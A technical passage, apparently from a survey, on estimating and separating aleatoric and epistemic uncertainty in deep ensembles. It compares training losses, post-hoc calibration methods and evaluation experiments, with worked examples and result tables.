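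Equal weighting (β = 1) makes estimates less accurate when the variance output correctly measures noise. Suppose a supplier estimates one average from 100 evenings, half with a noise variance of 1 and half with a noise variance of 9. The plain average has an error variance of 0.050. Weighting each evening by $1/\sigma^2$, as likelihood training does, lowers this to 0.018. Weighting by $1/\sigma$, as β = 0.5 does, gives about 0.023, which keeps most of the benefit. Seitzer and colleagues conclude that no single loss suits every task, because the right weighting depends on whether the difficult points are noisy or merely hard to learn.

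### Keeping the variance output from affecting the mean

Setting β to 1 does not fully restore squared-error training. The mean and variance outputs usually share most of the network's layers, and gradients from the variance output still change the features that the mean depends on. Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, block this route as well. Their loss is

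$$L = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2} + \frac{\log \sigma^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\lfloor\mu\rfloor)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where the variance output also receives the shared features as constants. Only the squared-error term can now change the mean or the shared layers.

Stirn and colleagues call a mean-variance network faithful if its mean is at least as accurate as that of the same network without the variance output. Their method guarantees this by making every update to the shared layers and the mean output identical to the update in the mean-only network. Two networks with the same random seed therefore make the same mean predictions throughout training. But if the mean-only network smooths over real structure or fits noise, the faithful network does too.

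The disadvantage is that the variance output must use features learned for predicting the mean. Jordahn and colleagues give the example $y = a x_1 + b x_2^2 \varepsilon$, in which $x_1$ determines the mean and $x_2$ determines the noise. Training for the mean alone may remove information about $x_2$ from the features, and a variance output attached to the last layer then cannot recover it.

Another approach changes what the network outputs. *Natural parameterisation*, which Jordahn and colleagues credit to Immer and colleagues, replaces the mean and variance with

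$$\eta_1 = \frac{\mu}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \eta_2 = -\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

*On the Identifiability and Estimation of Causal Location-Scale Noise Models* (2022) uses this form and keeps $\eta_2$ negative with an exponential. Rewriting the likelihood loss in these terms gives the gradients

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_1} = \mu - y, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \eta_2} = \mu^2 + \sigma^2 - y^2.$$

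Neither gradient is divided by the variance, although the loss is the same as before. The drawback is that the predicted mean now depends on both outputs, since $\mu = -\eta_1/(2\eta_2)$. For a household with a mean of 2.0 kilowatt-hours and a variance of 0.25, the correct outputs are 8 and −2. If the network instead outputs 8 and −2.2, its predicted mean falls to 1.82.

### Fitting the variance afterwards

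Jordahn and colleagues adapt Nix and Weigend's use of held-out data to deep networks. They train a network to predict only the mean, then freeze it. They then use held-out data to fit a linear variance predictor on each layer's features, and average the resulting distributions. Intermediate layers generally gave better variance estimates than the last layer, which is consistent with their concern that training for the mean discards information about the noise.

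They compared this with the other methods on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data. To make the comparison fair, they stopped every method according to the accuracy of its mean on held-out data, and used the same data to rescale the variances of the other methods by one constant each. The table gives the mean absolute error and the negative log-likelihood for three of the tasks (lower is better for both):

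| Training | Free energy of molecules: error | Likelihood loss | Age from a photograph: error | Likelihood loss | House prices: error | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean only, constant variance | 7.21 | −2.74 | 4.88 | 3.43 | 0.308 | 0.663 |
| Ordinary likelihood | 7.55 | −2.84 | 4.86 | 3.37 | 0.291 | 0.546 |
| Natural parameters | 7.47 | −2.85 | 4.90 | 3.41 | 0.289 | 0.596 |
| β-NLL | 7.11 | −2.90 | 4.87 | 3.32 | 0.304 | 0.434 |
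| Faithful | 7.21 | −1.48 | 4.88 | 3.60 | 0.303 | 0.494 |
| Variance fitted afterwards | 7.21 | −3.16 | 4.88 | 3.25 | 0.308 | 0.519 |

The errors differed by only a few per cent. Ordinary likelihood training was slightly worse than squared error on the molecules and slightly better on house prices, so the severe failure seen on the sine curve did not appear here. The faithful networks matched the accuracy of the mean-only networks, as the proof implies, but on free energy and age their variances scored worse than a single constant variance for all inputs. Stirn and colleagues had reported that faithful networks had the best variance calibration among the methods they compared. The two results are compatible if larger networks discard more of the information the variance output needs, but neither experiment tests that explanation directly.

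Fitting the variance afterwards needs little data. For one molecular property, fitting it on 200 held-out molecules, about 0.2% of the number in the training set, gave better results than training the networks in the usual way. The method also works on models that take too much compute to retrain. Jordahn and colleagues added variances to two chemistry models, each trained on 100 million molecules. The likelihood loss fell from 0.290 with a constant variance to −1.36 with the fitted variances for one model, and from −0.354 to −1.94 for the other.

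The method can score well without separating the two kinds of uncertainty. Every distribution in the average has the same mean, so the variance of the means is zero and the usual formula would label all the uncertainty aleatoric. But a network trained on limited data must also have some epistemic uncertainty, and Jordahn and colleagues note that the predicted variance absorbs the whole residual error. The method still had the best likelihood in two of the three tasks above, so a user who chose by likelihood there would have picked a method whose epistemic estimate is zero at every input, however unfamiliar.

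Calibration scores are also inconclusive, and they can rank methods differently than the likelihood does. On one of the two chemistry models, Jordahn and colleagues also tried a single variance predictor that received the features of all layers at once. It had a lower calibration error than the averaged version (0.105 against 0.133) but a much worse likelihood loss (2.07 against −1.36).

### Alternating between noise and function

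Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, aim at the split itself by giving each part of the uncertainty its own network:

1. Train a network for the mean with a constant variance, which amounts to squared error.
2. Freeze the mean and train a second network to predict the squared residuals, which become the aleatoric estimate.
3. Freeze the variances and train a Bayesian neural network, which gives a new mean and an epistemic estimate.
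4. Repeat the second and third steps several times, and keep the round in which the model gives the observed data the highest average probability.

The variance network models the squared residuals with a Gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive numbers. If an outcome is normal with variance $s^2$ and the predicted mean is correct, the squared residual follows a Gamma distribution with mean $s^2$. Using this distribution keeps high powers of the variance out of the gradients. The Bayesian network's task is also easier because it does not have to learn the function and the noise at the same time.

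The argument assumes that the error of the mean vanishes as the amount of data grows. With a finite data set, the squared residuals still include this error, so the Bayesian network assumes too much noise and fits the data less closely. Repeating the steps can correct this if the new mean is better, but the algorithm does not guarantee that it will be. The algorithm also fits the mean and the variance to the same data, so if the mean fits the noise, the residuals will be too small.

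Yi and Bessa report that the method separates the two kinds of uncertainty and improves the mean. They make clear that only two of their five groups of data sets can support the claim about separation, because only those two have a known level of noise. One group contains simulations of deforming materials, and the other contains face photographs that each have several age labels. They use the standard tabular and image data sets mainly to check the mean and the total uncertainty.

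### Conflicting results on accuracy

Two further experiments disagree about whether learning a variance harms the mean. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CAAL*, trained the same kind of ensemble with each loss in turn. The task was to predict how evenly chemical species are mixed across airborne particles. The ensembles started with 100 simulated scenarios and received 30 more in each of 20 rounds, chosen either at random or by a rule that used the uncertainty estimates. The table gives the lowest error that each ensemble reached:

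| Loss | Scenarios chosen at random | Scenarios chosen by ensemble spread |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary likelihood | 0.0684 | 0.0696 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 0.0687 | 0.0671 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 0.0702 | 0.0706 |
| Faithful | 0.0703 | 0.0670 |
| Natural parameters | 0.0772 | 0.0832 |
| Partly separated | 0.0682 | 0.0675 |

The last loss, Jiang and colleagues' own, trains the mean with squared error, as faithful training does, but passes a tenth of the usual variance gradient to the shared layers. They argue that completely blocking this gradient stops the features from adapting to the noise.

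The column for random choice is the cleaner test of the losses, because the uncertainty estimates did not affect which data were added. Ordinary likelihood did almost as well there as the best method. The small gaps deserve little weight, though. With the partly separated loss, an ensemble had a higher error when trained on all the scenarios (0.0728) than when trained on a random part of them (0.0682). Reporting the best of many rounds, or chance, can evidently change the error by more than most changes of loss do.

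Natural parameters are the exception, because their errors were clearly larger. But in Jordahn and colleagues' comparison they did about as well as ordinary likelihood, and on house prices the network had the same type of architecture as in *CAAL*. The training settings may explain the conflict, because Jiang and colleagues used one set of tuned settings for all the losses. Natural parameters are on a different scale from a mean and a variance, so a learning rate that suits one form may not suit the other.

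Cataldo (2026), in *Halo*, found that three existing forecasting models predicted electricity prices more accurately when they also learned to output a measure of noise. Across five markets and two measures of error, adding this output reduced the error in 28 of 30 comparisons. The average squared error fell by between 2.6% and 16.5%, depending on the model. Two of the models used β-NLL with β = 0.5, and the third used a distribution with heavier tails than the normal.

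The modified models benefited from a new search for good settings, while the originals kept their published ones. The search does not explain the whole gain, since one model's average squared error fell from 0.312 to 0.302 without it. The example of the 100 evenings suggests why learning the noise might help here. If prices are calm at some times and erratic at others, giving the erratic periods less weight should produce a better average forecast. Cataldo notes that the networks in which Stirn and colleagues found the opposite were much smaller and did not forecast time series, and he leaves open when each result should hold.

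### Making the members differ

The repairs so far concern the variance output and affect the ensemble spread only indirectly, through the mean. Changing the spread on purpose requires training networks that differ in more than their random seeds.

Bootstrap resampling gives each member its own random sample of the training data. In the earlier example of a model that predicts one average from 25 evenings, every member of an ordinary ensemble makes the same prediction, so the spread is 0 although the data variance is 0.01. If each member receives 25 draws with replacement from those evenings, the expected spread is 0.0096, close to the data variance.

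However, each evening has a 36% chance of being absent from a given member's data. If the records contain a single hard frost, about a third of the members are trained without it. Those members will probably disagree with the others about frosts, as one would want, but they will also predict frosts less well. This trade-off fits the finding of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues that resampling made their results worse. The comparisons in *Position* also showed that resampling does not reliably raise the spread in practice.

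Random prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, add a fixed random network to each member:

$$\mu_m(x) = g_m(x) + p_m(x).$$

Training changes $g_m$ but never $p_m$. Near the data, $g_m$ learns to make up the difference between $p_m$ and the outcomes, so the members agree. Far from the data, nothing forces $g_m$ to cancel $p_m$, and the members disagree because each has a different $p_m$.

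In the two-weight example from the discussion of posterior draws, the data do not constrain the second weight, so a penalty that pulls every trained weight towards zero would remove all disagreement about it. With a random prior function, the penalty acts only on $g_m$, so the second weight of $p_m$ keeps its original variance $\tau^2$. At the new input (1, 2), the spread is then $4\tau^2$, which equals the posterior variance.

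The method still requires choosing $\tau$, and a poor choice distorts the size of the spread, as badly scaled starting weights do. The linear result is also only a guide for neural networks, since a flexible $g_m$ might still cancel $p_m$ well beyond the data.

A more direct method is to reward disagreement in the loss. One version subtracts a multiple of the spread from the members' average squared error:

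$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-y)^2 - \lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 = (\mu_*-y)^2 + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

The equality holds because the members' average squared error is the squared error of their mean plus the spread. If λ is below 1, the loss still penalises spread, but less strongly. If λ is 1, the loss depends only on the ensemble mean, so two members that both predict 2.1 kilowatt-hours have the same loss as two that predict 0.1 and 4.1. If λ is above 1, moving the members' predictions apart can lower the loss without limit. The spread at the training inputs therefore depends on λ and on when training stops, and need not reflect how much the data leave unknown.

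In classification, forcing members to disagree can also reduce accuracy. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) found that encouraging disagreement could help ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones, and that discouraging it in large ones often did little harm. This would make sense if large networks already label most inputs correctly with high confidence, because they could then disagree more only if some became less certain or wrong. The result concerns predictive performance, so extra disagreement far from the training data might still improve an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

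Sharing layers has the opposite effect on disagreement. Some ensembles, including one used for robot control, save computation by giving the members a common trunk and separate final layers. If the trunk accounts for 90% of a network's computation, five members require as much computation as 1.4 full networks instead of 5. But if the trunk assigns the same features to a hard frost as to an ordinary cold evening, each member's prediction is the same for both, and so is the spread, however much the final layers differ. Fully separate networks can make the same mistake, but each has to make it independently. Any error from the trunk is part of the shared error, which the spread leaves out.

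### Scaling the two estimates separately

Many training choices affect the spread, so another option is to correct it after training. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) point out in *JUCAL* that people choose settings such as the learning rate, batch size and weight penalty with little thought for how much the members will disagree. The two estimates can also be wrong in opposite directions. Too much regularisation, for example, tends to make the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic estimate too low. Temperature scaling, the usual correction for classifiers, can't raise one estimate while lowering the other because it makes the ensemble's combined prediction more or less confident everywhere.

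*JUCAL* uses two constants. A classifier computes a score for each label, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. Writing $f_m$ for a member's logits and $\bar f$ for their average over the members, the corrected prediction is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m-\bar f)}{c_1}\right).$$

Raising $c_1$ makes each member less confident, which mainly raises the aleatoric estimate. Raising $c_2$ moves the members further from their average. The procedure tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood on held-out data.

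In an example with two members and two labels, each member can be described by the difference between its two logits. If the differences are 1 and 3, the members give the first label probabilities of 73% and 95%, or 84% on average. Setting $c_2$ to 2 changes the differences to 0 and 4, and the probabilities to 50% and 98%, or 74% on average. The epistemic estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.18 nats, while the aleatoric estimate stays at about 0.39. If both differences are 2, the predictions do not change, so the constant mainly affects inputs on which the members already disagreed.

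Heiss and colleagues tested the method on language models that others had fine-tuned to classify text, using six data sets, each in full and reduced to 10% of its data. Compared with the best existing corrections, the method reduced the likelihood loss by up to 15% and the number of labels needed to include the right one with high confidence by up to 20%. On most of the data sets and measures, five models corrected this way did better than fifty with ordinary temperature scaling. *CLEAR* (2025) applies the same idea to regression, with two constants for 95% prediction intervals.

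These are useful improvements in the total uncertainty, but they do not show that each constant has corrected the component it is named after. A simplified version for regression makes the difficulty visible. Suppose an ensemble gives these estimates for electricity use, and held-out records supply the squared errors:

| | Average variance output | Spread | Average squared error on held-out evenings |
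|---|---|---|---|
| Mild evenings | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Hard frosts | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.72 |

The total matches in both rows only when the constants are 0.8 for the variance output and 12 for the spread. The corrected estimates for hard frosts are then 0.24 aleatoric and 0.48 epistemic. These could be correct if the members share a large error in frosts. But the squared errors would be the same if electricity use were more erratic in a frost, with a noise variance of 0.70 and hardly any error in the predicted mean. The procedure would then produce the same constants and classify two thirds of the uncertainty as epistemic, although more records would barely reduce it.

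Multiplying the spread by a constant also can't help where the members make the same mistake and barely disagree, as on the left side of the sine simulation in *Position*. Twelve times a spread near zero is still near zero, so any correction there has to come from the constant for the variance output.

Heiss and colleagues offer one piece of evidence about the components themselves, a comparison of the corrected estimates at 10% and 100% of the training data. With fifty models, the epistemic estimate was substantially lower at 100% on all six data sets, and with five models on five of the six. The aleatoric estimate showed no consistent tendency to fall. This is the pattern one would hope for, and a split that counted all the uncertainty as aleatoric would not produce it. But an epistemic estimate that was ten times too small at both sizes would show the same decline, and Heiss and colleagues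 say more research is needed before anyone can use the scale of these estimates to decide how much data to collect.

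## Experiments that add label noise or remove training data

With real data, nobody knows the true noise or the true function, so the aleatoric and epistemic estimates cannot be compared with true values. But an experimenter can change a real data set in ways that should affect mainly one of the estimates, and in a predictable direction. Adding random errors to the training labels makes the outcome noisier, so the aleatoric estimate should rise. Deleting training examples leaves the noise unchanged but makes the function harder to learn, so the epistemic estimate should rise. Leaving out a whole class of images, or nearly all the records of one group, should raise the epistemic estimate for the missing cases.

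### Consistency and orthogonality

An estimate of one kind of uncertainty should change with that kind and not with the other. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026) call the first requirement consistency and the second orthogonality. Orthogonality applies only when the true amounts of the two kinds are unrelated, since otherwise even perfect estimates would change together.

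Consistency is not enough to show that two estimates separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Suppose a user reports the total variance, 0.29 for the five household models, as both estimates. Adding label noise raises the total, and so does removing training data, so both estimates are consistent even though the user has separated nothing. Only a test of orthogonality, which checks whether each estimate stays the same when the other kind of uncertainty changes, reveals the problem.

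De Jong and colleagues add noise by swapping labels at random and leaving the images unchanged. Corrupting the images might make the labels less predictable, but it might only make the relation between image and label more complex, which is a source of epistemic uncertainty. They also reject disagreement among human annotators as a reference for noise, because people may disagree about an image that is hard to read but not truly ambiguous.

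### Changing the method but not the data

An earlier study kept the data fixed and varied the method. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reason that aleatoric uncertainty belongs to the data, so its estimate should not depend on how the epistemic estimate is made. They compared an ensemble of five networks with Monte Carlo dropout, a close relative called DropConnect, and Flipout, which learns a normal distribution for each weight. The regression task was

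$$y = x\sin x + \varepsilon_1 x + \varepsilon_2,$$

with 1,000 training points between 0 and 10. The standard deviation of the noise is about ten times as large at $x = 10$ as at $x = 0$.

The aleatoric estimates depended on the method. Beyond $x = 10$, where there were no training data, the ensemble's and Flipout's estimates levelled off, while a single mean-variance network's estimate kept rising with the true noise. The loss also affected the epistemic estimates. With β-NLL, the ensemble spread rose more beyond the training data than with ordinary likelihood training, but Flipout's epistemic estimate fell. Dropout and DropConnect overestimated epistemic uncertainty even where data were plentiful.

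Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori conclude that the two estimates interact, and they recommend ensembles trained with β-NLL for regression. The estimates change with the method and loss, which supports the first conclusion. The flat noise estimate beyond $x = 10$ is weaker evidence, because the training data do not determine how noisy the outcome is there. The comparison is also largely visual. In a second task, classifying emotions in photographs of faces, Flipout's epistemic estimate was practically zero for each of the five most ambiguous test images, even when its prediction was wrong.

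### Putting a number on the separation

de Jong and colleagues turn the two requirements into a score. They used four classification data sets: two of small images, one of wines and one of recordings of brain activity. In one experiment they trained on between 1% and 100% of the data, and in the other they swapped between 0% and 100% of the labels. The drop in test accuracy stands in for the uncertainty they added, $U_e$ in the first experiment and $U_a$ in the second. With $u_a$ and $u_e$ for the two estimates and $\rho$ for the ordinary correlation across runs, the score is

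$$\frac{|\rho(u_a,U_e)| + |1-\rho(u_e,U_e)| + |1-\rho(u_a,U_a)| + |\rho(u_e,U_a)|}{4}.$$

A perfect separation scores 0. Reporting the total under both labels would score 0.5, provided that the total followed the loss of accuracy exactly.

The table shows correlations averaged over the four data sets, using absolute values where the ideal is 0. The last column is calculated from the other four. Most rows use the entropy split for classifiers, and the last row uses a mean and a variance for each logit.

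| Method | Less data: aleatoric (ideal 0) | Less data: epistemic (ideal 1) | Label noise: aleatoric (ideal 1) | Label noise: epistemic (ideal 0) | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Flipout, entropy | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, entropy | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| DropConnect, entropy | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
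| Deep ensemble, logit variances | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.60 |

The deep ensemble with the entropy split is almost perfectly consistent, but neither of its estimates is orthogonal. De Jong and colleagues call it the best combination overall, although on these averages Flipout's score is slightly lower. All the scores are closer to 0.5 than to 0.

They also left one class out of the training data, but excluded this third manipulation from the score because both estimates rose for the missing class. The deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate was as good as its epistemic estimate at distinguishing the missing class from the others.

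The score also has a weakness, because a correlation ignores the size of a change. Suppose label noise raises the aleatoric estimate steadily from 0.25 to 0.50 and the epistemic estimate steadily from 0.040 to 0.041. The epistemic estimate then has a correlation of 1 with the noise, the worst possible result, even though it has barely changed. An epistemic estimate that is far too small can also get a perfect consistency score if it falls smoothly as data are added. This may partly explain why Flipout scores well here after doing so badly in the earlier study. The later study also set Flipout up differently, using it only near the output and giving the weights a prior.

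*Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a measure that does account for size. The paper randomises 10% to 50% of the training labels, then divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric estimate. It treats a ratio above 0.3 as substantial contamination. In the example above, the ratio is only 0.025.

### Why deleting data changes the noise estimate

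When de Jong and colleagues deleted training data, the deep ensemble's aleatoric estimate fell on all four data sets, with correlations between −0.76 and −0.97. If the ensemble had counted misfit as noise, the estimate would have risen. Overfitting probably explains the drop. It makes a variance output too small when few labels constrain the mean, and similarly makes a classifier too confident. To prevent underfitting, the researchers had the networks make more passes through the data as the training set shrank. Networks with 1% of the data made 100 times as many passes as networks with all of it, which was probably enough to fit individual labels.

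They also tried keeping the number of passes fixed on a small artificial data set. With few examples, the networks then learned too simple a boundary between the classes, and the aleatoric estimate rose. Removing data can therefore raise or lower the aleatoric estimate, depending on how long training lasts. In the corrected ensembles of Heiss and colleagues, the aleatoric estimate did not consistently fall as data were added. An aleatoric estimate passes the test if it stays flat, but it can also stay flat because overfitting and underfitting happen to cancel out.

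### Why label noise changes the spread

Noisy labels can make the members of an ensemble disagree because each fits the noise a little differently. In the earlier example of a model that predicts one average from 25 evenings, every member reached the same minimum and the spread was zero. Suppose instead that training takes one random evening at a time and always moves the prediction a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards that evening's record. The prediction never settles, and where it ends up depends on the last few records. After many steps, the variance between members is

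$$\frac{\eta}{2-\eta}\,s^2,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the records. With $\eta = 0.1$, a variance of 0.25 gives a spread of about 0.013, and a variance of 0.50 gives about 0.026. Doubling the noise doubles the disagreement.

Some increase is correct, however, because the data variance of an average over 25 evenings is $s^2/25$, which also doubles, from 0.01 to 0.02. A perfect epistemic estimate would double along with the noise, and the ratio in *Not Just How Much, But Where* would be 1, the value that indicates complete mixing. The usual expectation that label noise should leave the epistemic estimate unchanged is therefore wrong for a variance in regression, at least in this simple case.

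The label-noise test works better for classification with mutual information. If a model estimates the probability $p$ of a positive label from $n$ labels, the variance of its estimate is $p(1-p)/n$. Dividing by $2p(1-p)$, as in Jain and Bates's approximation, gives a mutual information of about $1/(2n)$, which doesn't depend on the noise. The equivalent for regression is the epistemic variance divided by twice the noise variance, which is 0.02 at both noise levels in the 25 evenings example. Since the spread in regression is expected to grow with the noise, a label-noise test there should check whether it grows faster than the noise.

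### Correlation from one input to the next

Another way to look for mixing is to compare the two estimates across the inputs of an unaltered data set. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) did this for twelve methods, including a deep ensemble of five networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. Corrupting the ImageNet test images to add epistemic uncertainty lowered the correlations only slightly.

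Mucsányi and colleagues suspect that the estimates move together because they come from the same logits. A two-label example shows how this can happen. Two members whose logit differences are 5 and 7 both give the first label a probability above 99%. Two members whose differences are 0 and 2 give it 50% and 88%. The gap between the logits is the same, but the estimates are very different:

| Logit differences of the two members | Aleatoric estimate (nats) | Epistemic estimate (nats) |
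|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.024 | 0.001 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.529 | 0.090 |

When the ensemble members are confident, converting their logits to probabilities removes most of their disagreement. Both estimates are therefore low for clear images and higher for ambiguous ones, even if the members' logits differ by the same amount on every image.

The estimates may also correlate because the true uncertainties do. Inherently ambiguous inputs may be rare in the training data, which would make both kinds of uncertainty high for them. De Jong and colleagues prove that valid estimates must correlate if the true uncertainties do, so a high correlation alone does not show that the separation has failed.

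Mucsányi and colleagues anticipated this objection and report that ambiguous images are undersampled in ImageNet. To measure how much correlation is inevitable, they replaced the aleatoric estimate with the entropy of labels from several human annotators. The rank correlation between this entropy and the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45 on ImageNet and 0.39 on CIFAR-10, far below the correlations between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates.

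These figures are only a rough ceiling, because a handful of annotators measure ambiguity imprecisely, and random measurement error weakens a correlation. For example, if the entropy of their labels had a correlation of 0.7 with the true ambiguity, a true correlation of 0.64 would be measured as 0.45. But the epistemic estimates may contain some aleatoric uncertainty, which would make the figures too high. Neither problem makes it likely that the data alone account for correlations above 0.93.

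In the same benchmark, the rank correlation was only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary classifier and an estimate based on how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The distance-based estimate was unrelated to annotator disagreement and was the best at detecting corrupted images. But its developers' procedure requires examples of unusual images, and the ones used here had the same kind and severity of corruption as the test images. Its advantage disappeared at the next level of severity.

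Two estimates can be highly correlated across inputs and still respond differently when the data change. de Jong and colleagues trained an ensemble of three networks on ImageNet from scratch and found that its epistemic estimate was both consistent and orthogonal, while its aleatoric estimate was still not orthogonal. To save computation, they used a single run with four training set sizes and four levels of label noise, so each correlation is computed from only four points. Pretraining may also matter. The networks in the benchmark by Mucsányi and colleagues were pretrained, and de Jong and colleagues found that fine-tuned models differed in orthogonality from models trained from scratch.

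### What carries over to regression

Several causes of mixing in these experiments are specific to classification. One is the conversion from logits to probabilities. Another is that entropy, unlike variance, has a maximum, so the epistemic estimate must be zero when the aleatoric estimate reaches that maximum.

The poor score of the logit-variance method in the last row of the table is weak evidence about mean-variance networks in regression. Each member outputs means and variances, as in regression, but the method then draws logits around the average prediction, converts them to probabilities and takes the entropy. Label noise moves the average logits closer together, which raises this entropy for both estimates even if neither variance changes. In regression, users read the two variances directly.

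Misfit and overfitting still affect the variance output, and shared error still cancels out of the spread. But in the simulated regression problems of Wizgall and colleagues, a neural network ensemble's estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty were correlated only about as much as the true values.

In *Evaluation methodology for disentangled uncertainty quantification on regression models*, Pasini, Arlotti and colleagues (2024) used seven years of real weekly demand for industrial gas in 29 series, which they sorted into groups of low, medium and high variability. They deleted 98% or 100% of one group's training data and compared the resulting forecasting model with one trained on all the data. Their indicator depends on the epistemic estimate relative to the aleatoric one, so it avoids the problem with raw variances described above.

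Deleting 98% of the medium group raised the prediction error for that group and hardly changed the aleatoric estimates. The epistemic indicator rose significantly for the deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a random forest, but not for deep evidential regression. Across eight variants of the experiment, on real and synthetic data, the deep ensemble and dropout passed almost every time. Every method had difficulty when the missing group was the low-variability one.

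This is good evidence that the spread can respond to missing data in a real regression task while the noise estimate changes little. But Pasini and colleagues tested whether the epistemic indicator rose, not whether it rose enough to cover the extra error. They also count bias as aleatoric because the chosen model cannot remove it, whereas Hüllermeier and Waegeman count it as epistemic. An ensemble can therefore pass their test even if all its members make the same large error about the missing group.

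*Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* (2026) varied the amount of training data for a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. With more data, the epistemic estimates generally fell and the aleatoric estimates stayed largely the same. The paper concludes that the two kinds of uncertainty are easier to separate in regression than in classification.

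In the age study, deep ensembles gave low epistemic estimates throughout, and these responded less to the amount of data than those of other methods. The paper suggests that diversity among the members makes the ensemble robust, and warns that this robustness may hide a shortage of data. But diversity alone would increase the spread of their predictions, so a simpler explanation is that the members made similar errors when data were scarce.

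Label noise has had less attention in regression. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) tests it on the curve $x \sin x$, with noise that is greatest around $x = 0$ and is scaled by 1, 1.5 and 3. Like Johnson and colleagues, it trains on two labels per input and uses the covariance between the model's two predictions as the epistemic estimate. With 1,000 pairs, this estimate was high only outside the range of the training data and did not change with the noise level. When the model trained on single labels instead, the epistemic estimate peaked around $x = 0$, as the aleatoric estimate did.

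Tripling the noise multiplies its variance by nine, and the data variance should grow by about the same factor. An estimate that stays constant does not capture that increase, though with 1,000 pairs the data variance may have been too small to notice at any of the three noise levels.

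## Benchmark tests on unfamiliar inputs and with larger models

In most of the experiments above, researchers changed the training data. The standard benchmarks keep it fixed and change the test inputs, for example by blurring photographs or mixing in pictures of things that were not in the training data.

### What the benchmarks score

Some benchmarks score calibration under distribution shift, usually with the expected calibration error for classifiers. This measure sorts predictions into bins by confidence (the probability of the predicted label) and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins. An ensemble's confidence comes from its averaged probabilities, so the score depends only on the total uncertainty. Averaging can improve calibration even when the members disagree by the wrong amount. The highest probability in an average never exceeds the average of the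 members' highest probabilities, so an ensemble is at most as confident as its members are on average. This helps when the members are overconfident, as networks often are on shifted data.

Other benchmarks test how well uncertainty estimates detect unfamiliar inputs. The usual score is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher estimate than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. The score depends only on the order of the estimates, not their size. An estimate that responded only to the type of camera could score 1 if the unfamiliar photographs came from a different camera. A good epistemic estimate could also get a lower score, because a clear picture of a horse from a new source may be easy to classify and should then get a low estimate.

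Refusal tests let the model pass its most uncertain cases to a person. The expected error matters in these tests, whatever its cause. Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation*, combined three programs that outline the hippocampus, a part of the brain, on MRI scans. They flagged scans with high uncertainty and checked how many of the bad outlines this caught. Flagging by total entropy caught 91.7% of the outlines that overlapped too little with an expert's, while flagging by the programs' disagreement caught 83%. When they judged outlines by their distance from the expert's instead, the figures were 88.9% and 55.6%. Total entropy did better on both criteria, so a user choosing a method by this test would have no reason to consider how the method divides the total into epistemic and aleatoric parts.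 Flagging by total entropy would still send about 35 of every 100 scans to a clinician, of which roughly 15 would be real failures.

### Where ensembles rank

Deep ensembles owe much of their reputation to two older comparisons. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues found that ensembles were less overconfident on shifted data than other methods. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2020) compared methods for computer vision and found that ensembles often performed better than the alternatives.

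Recent work still ranks deep ensembles at or near the top. Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard but also rate some methods that need only one network and one pass as top-tier at detecting unfamiliar inputs. These ratings are qualitative judgements of the literature, not new measurements.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) provides numbers. It follows the protocol of Ovadia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and compares a single network, Monte Carlo dropout, a deep ensemble and BatchEnsemble, a cheaper ensemble whose members share most of their weights. The deep ensemble did best overall, while BatchEnsemble behaved much like a single network. The table gives the deep ensemble's results on the ordinary test images and on the most heavily corrupted ones:

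| | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95.2% | 57.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.007 | 0.206 |
| Total uncertainty (entropy) | 0.136 | 0.593 |
| Spread (epistemic estimate) | 0.037 | 0.176 |

The ensemble, the best of the four methods, was still badly calibrated on the corrupted images. Its accuracy was 57.5%, and if the calibration error is all overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%. The spread rose almost fivefold, as expected of an epistemic estimate, but the rest of the entropy also rose about fourfold, from 0.099 to 0.417, so the spread's share of the total went only from 27% to 30%. The calibration error can't show which of the two parts was too small.

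### A single larger network

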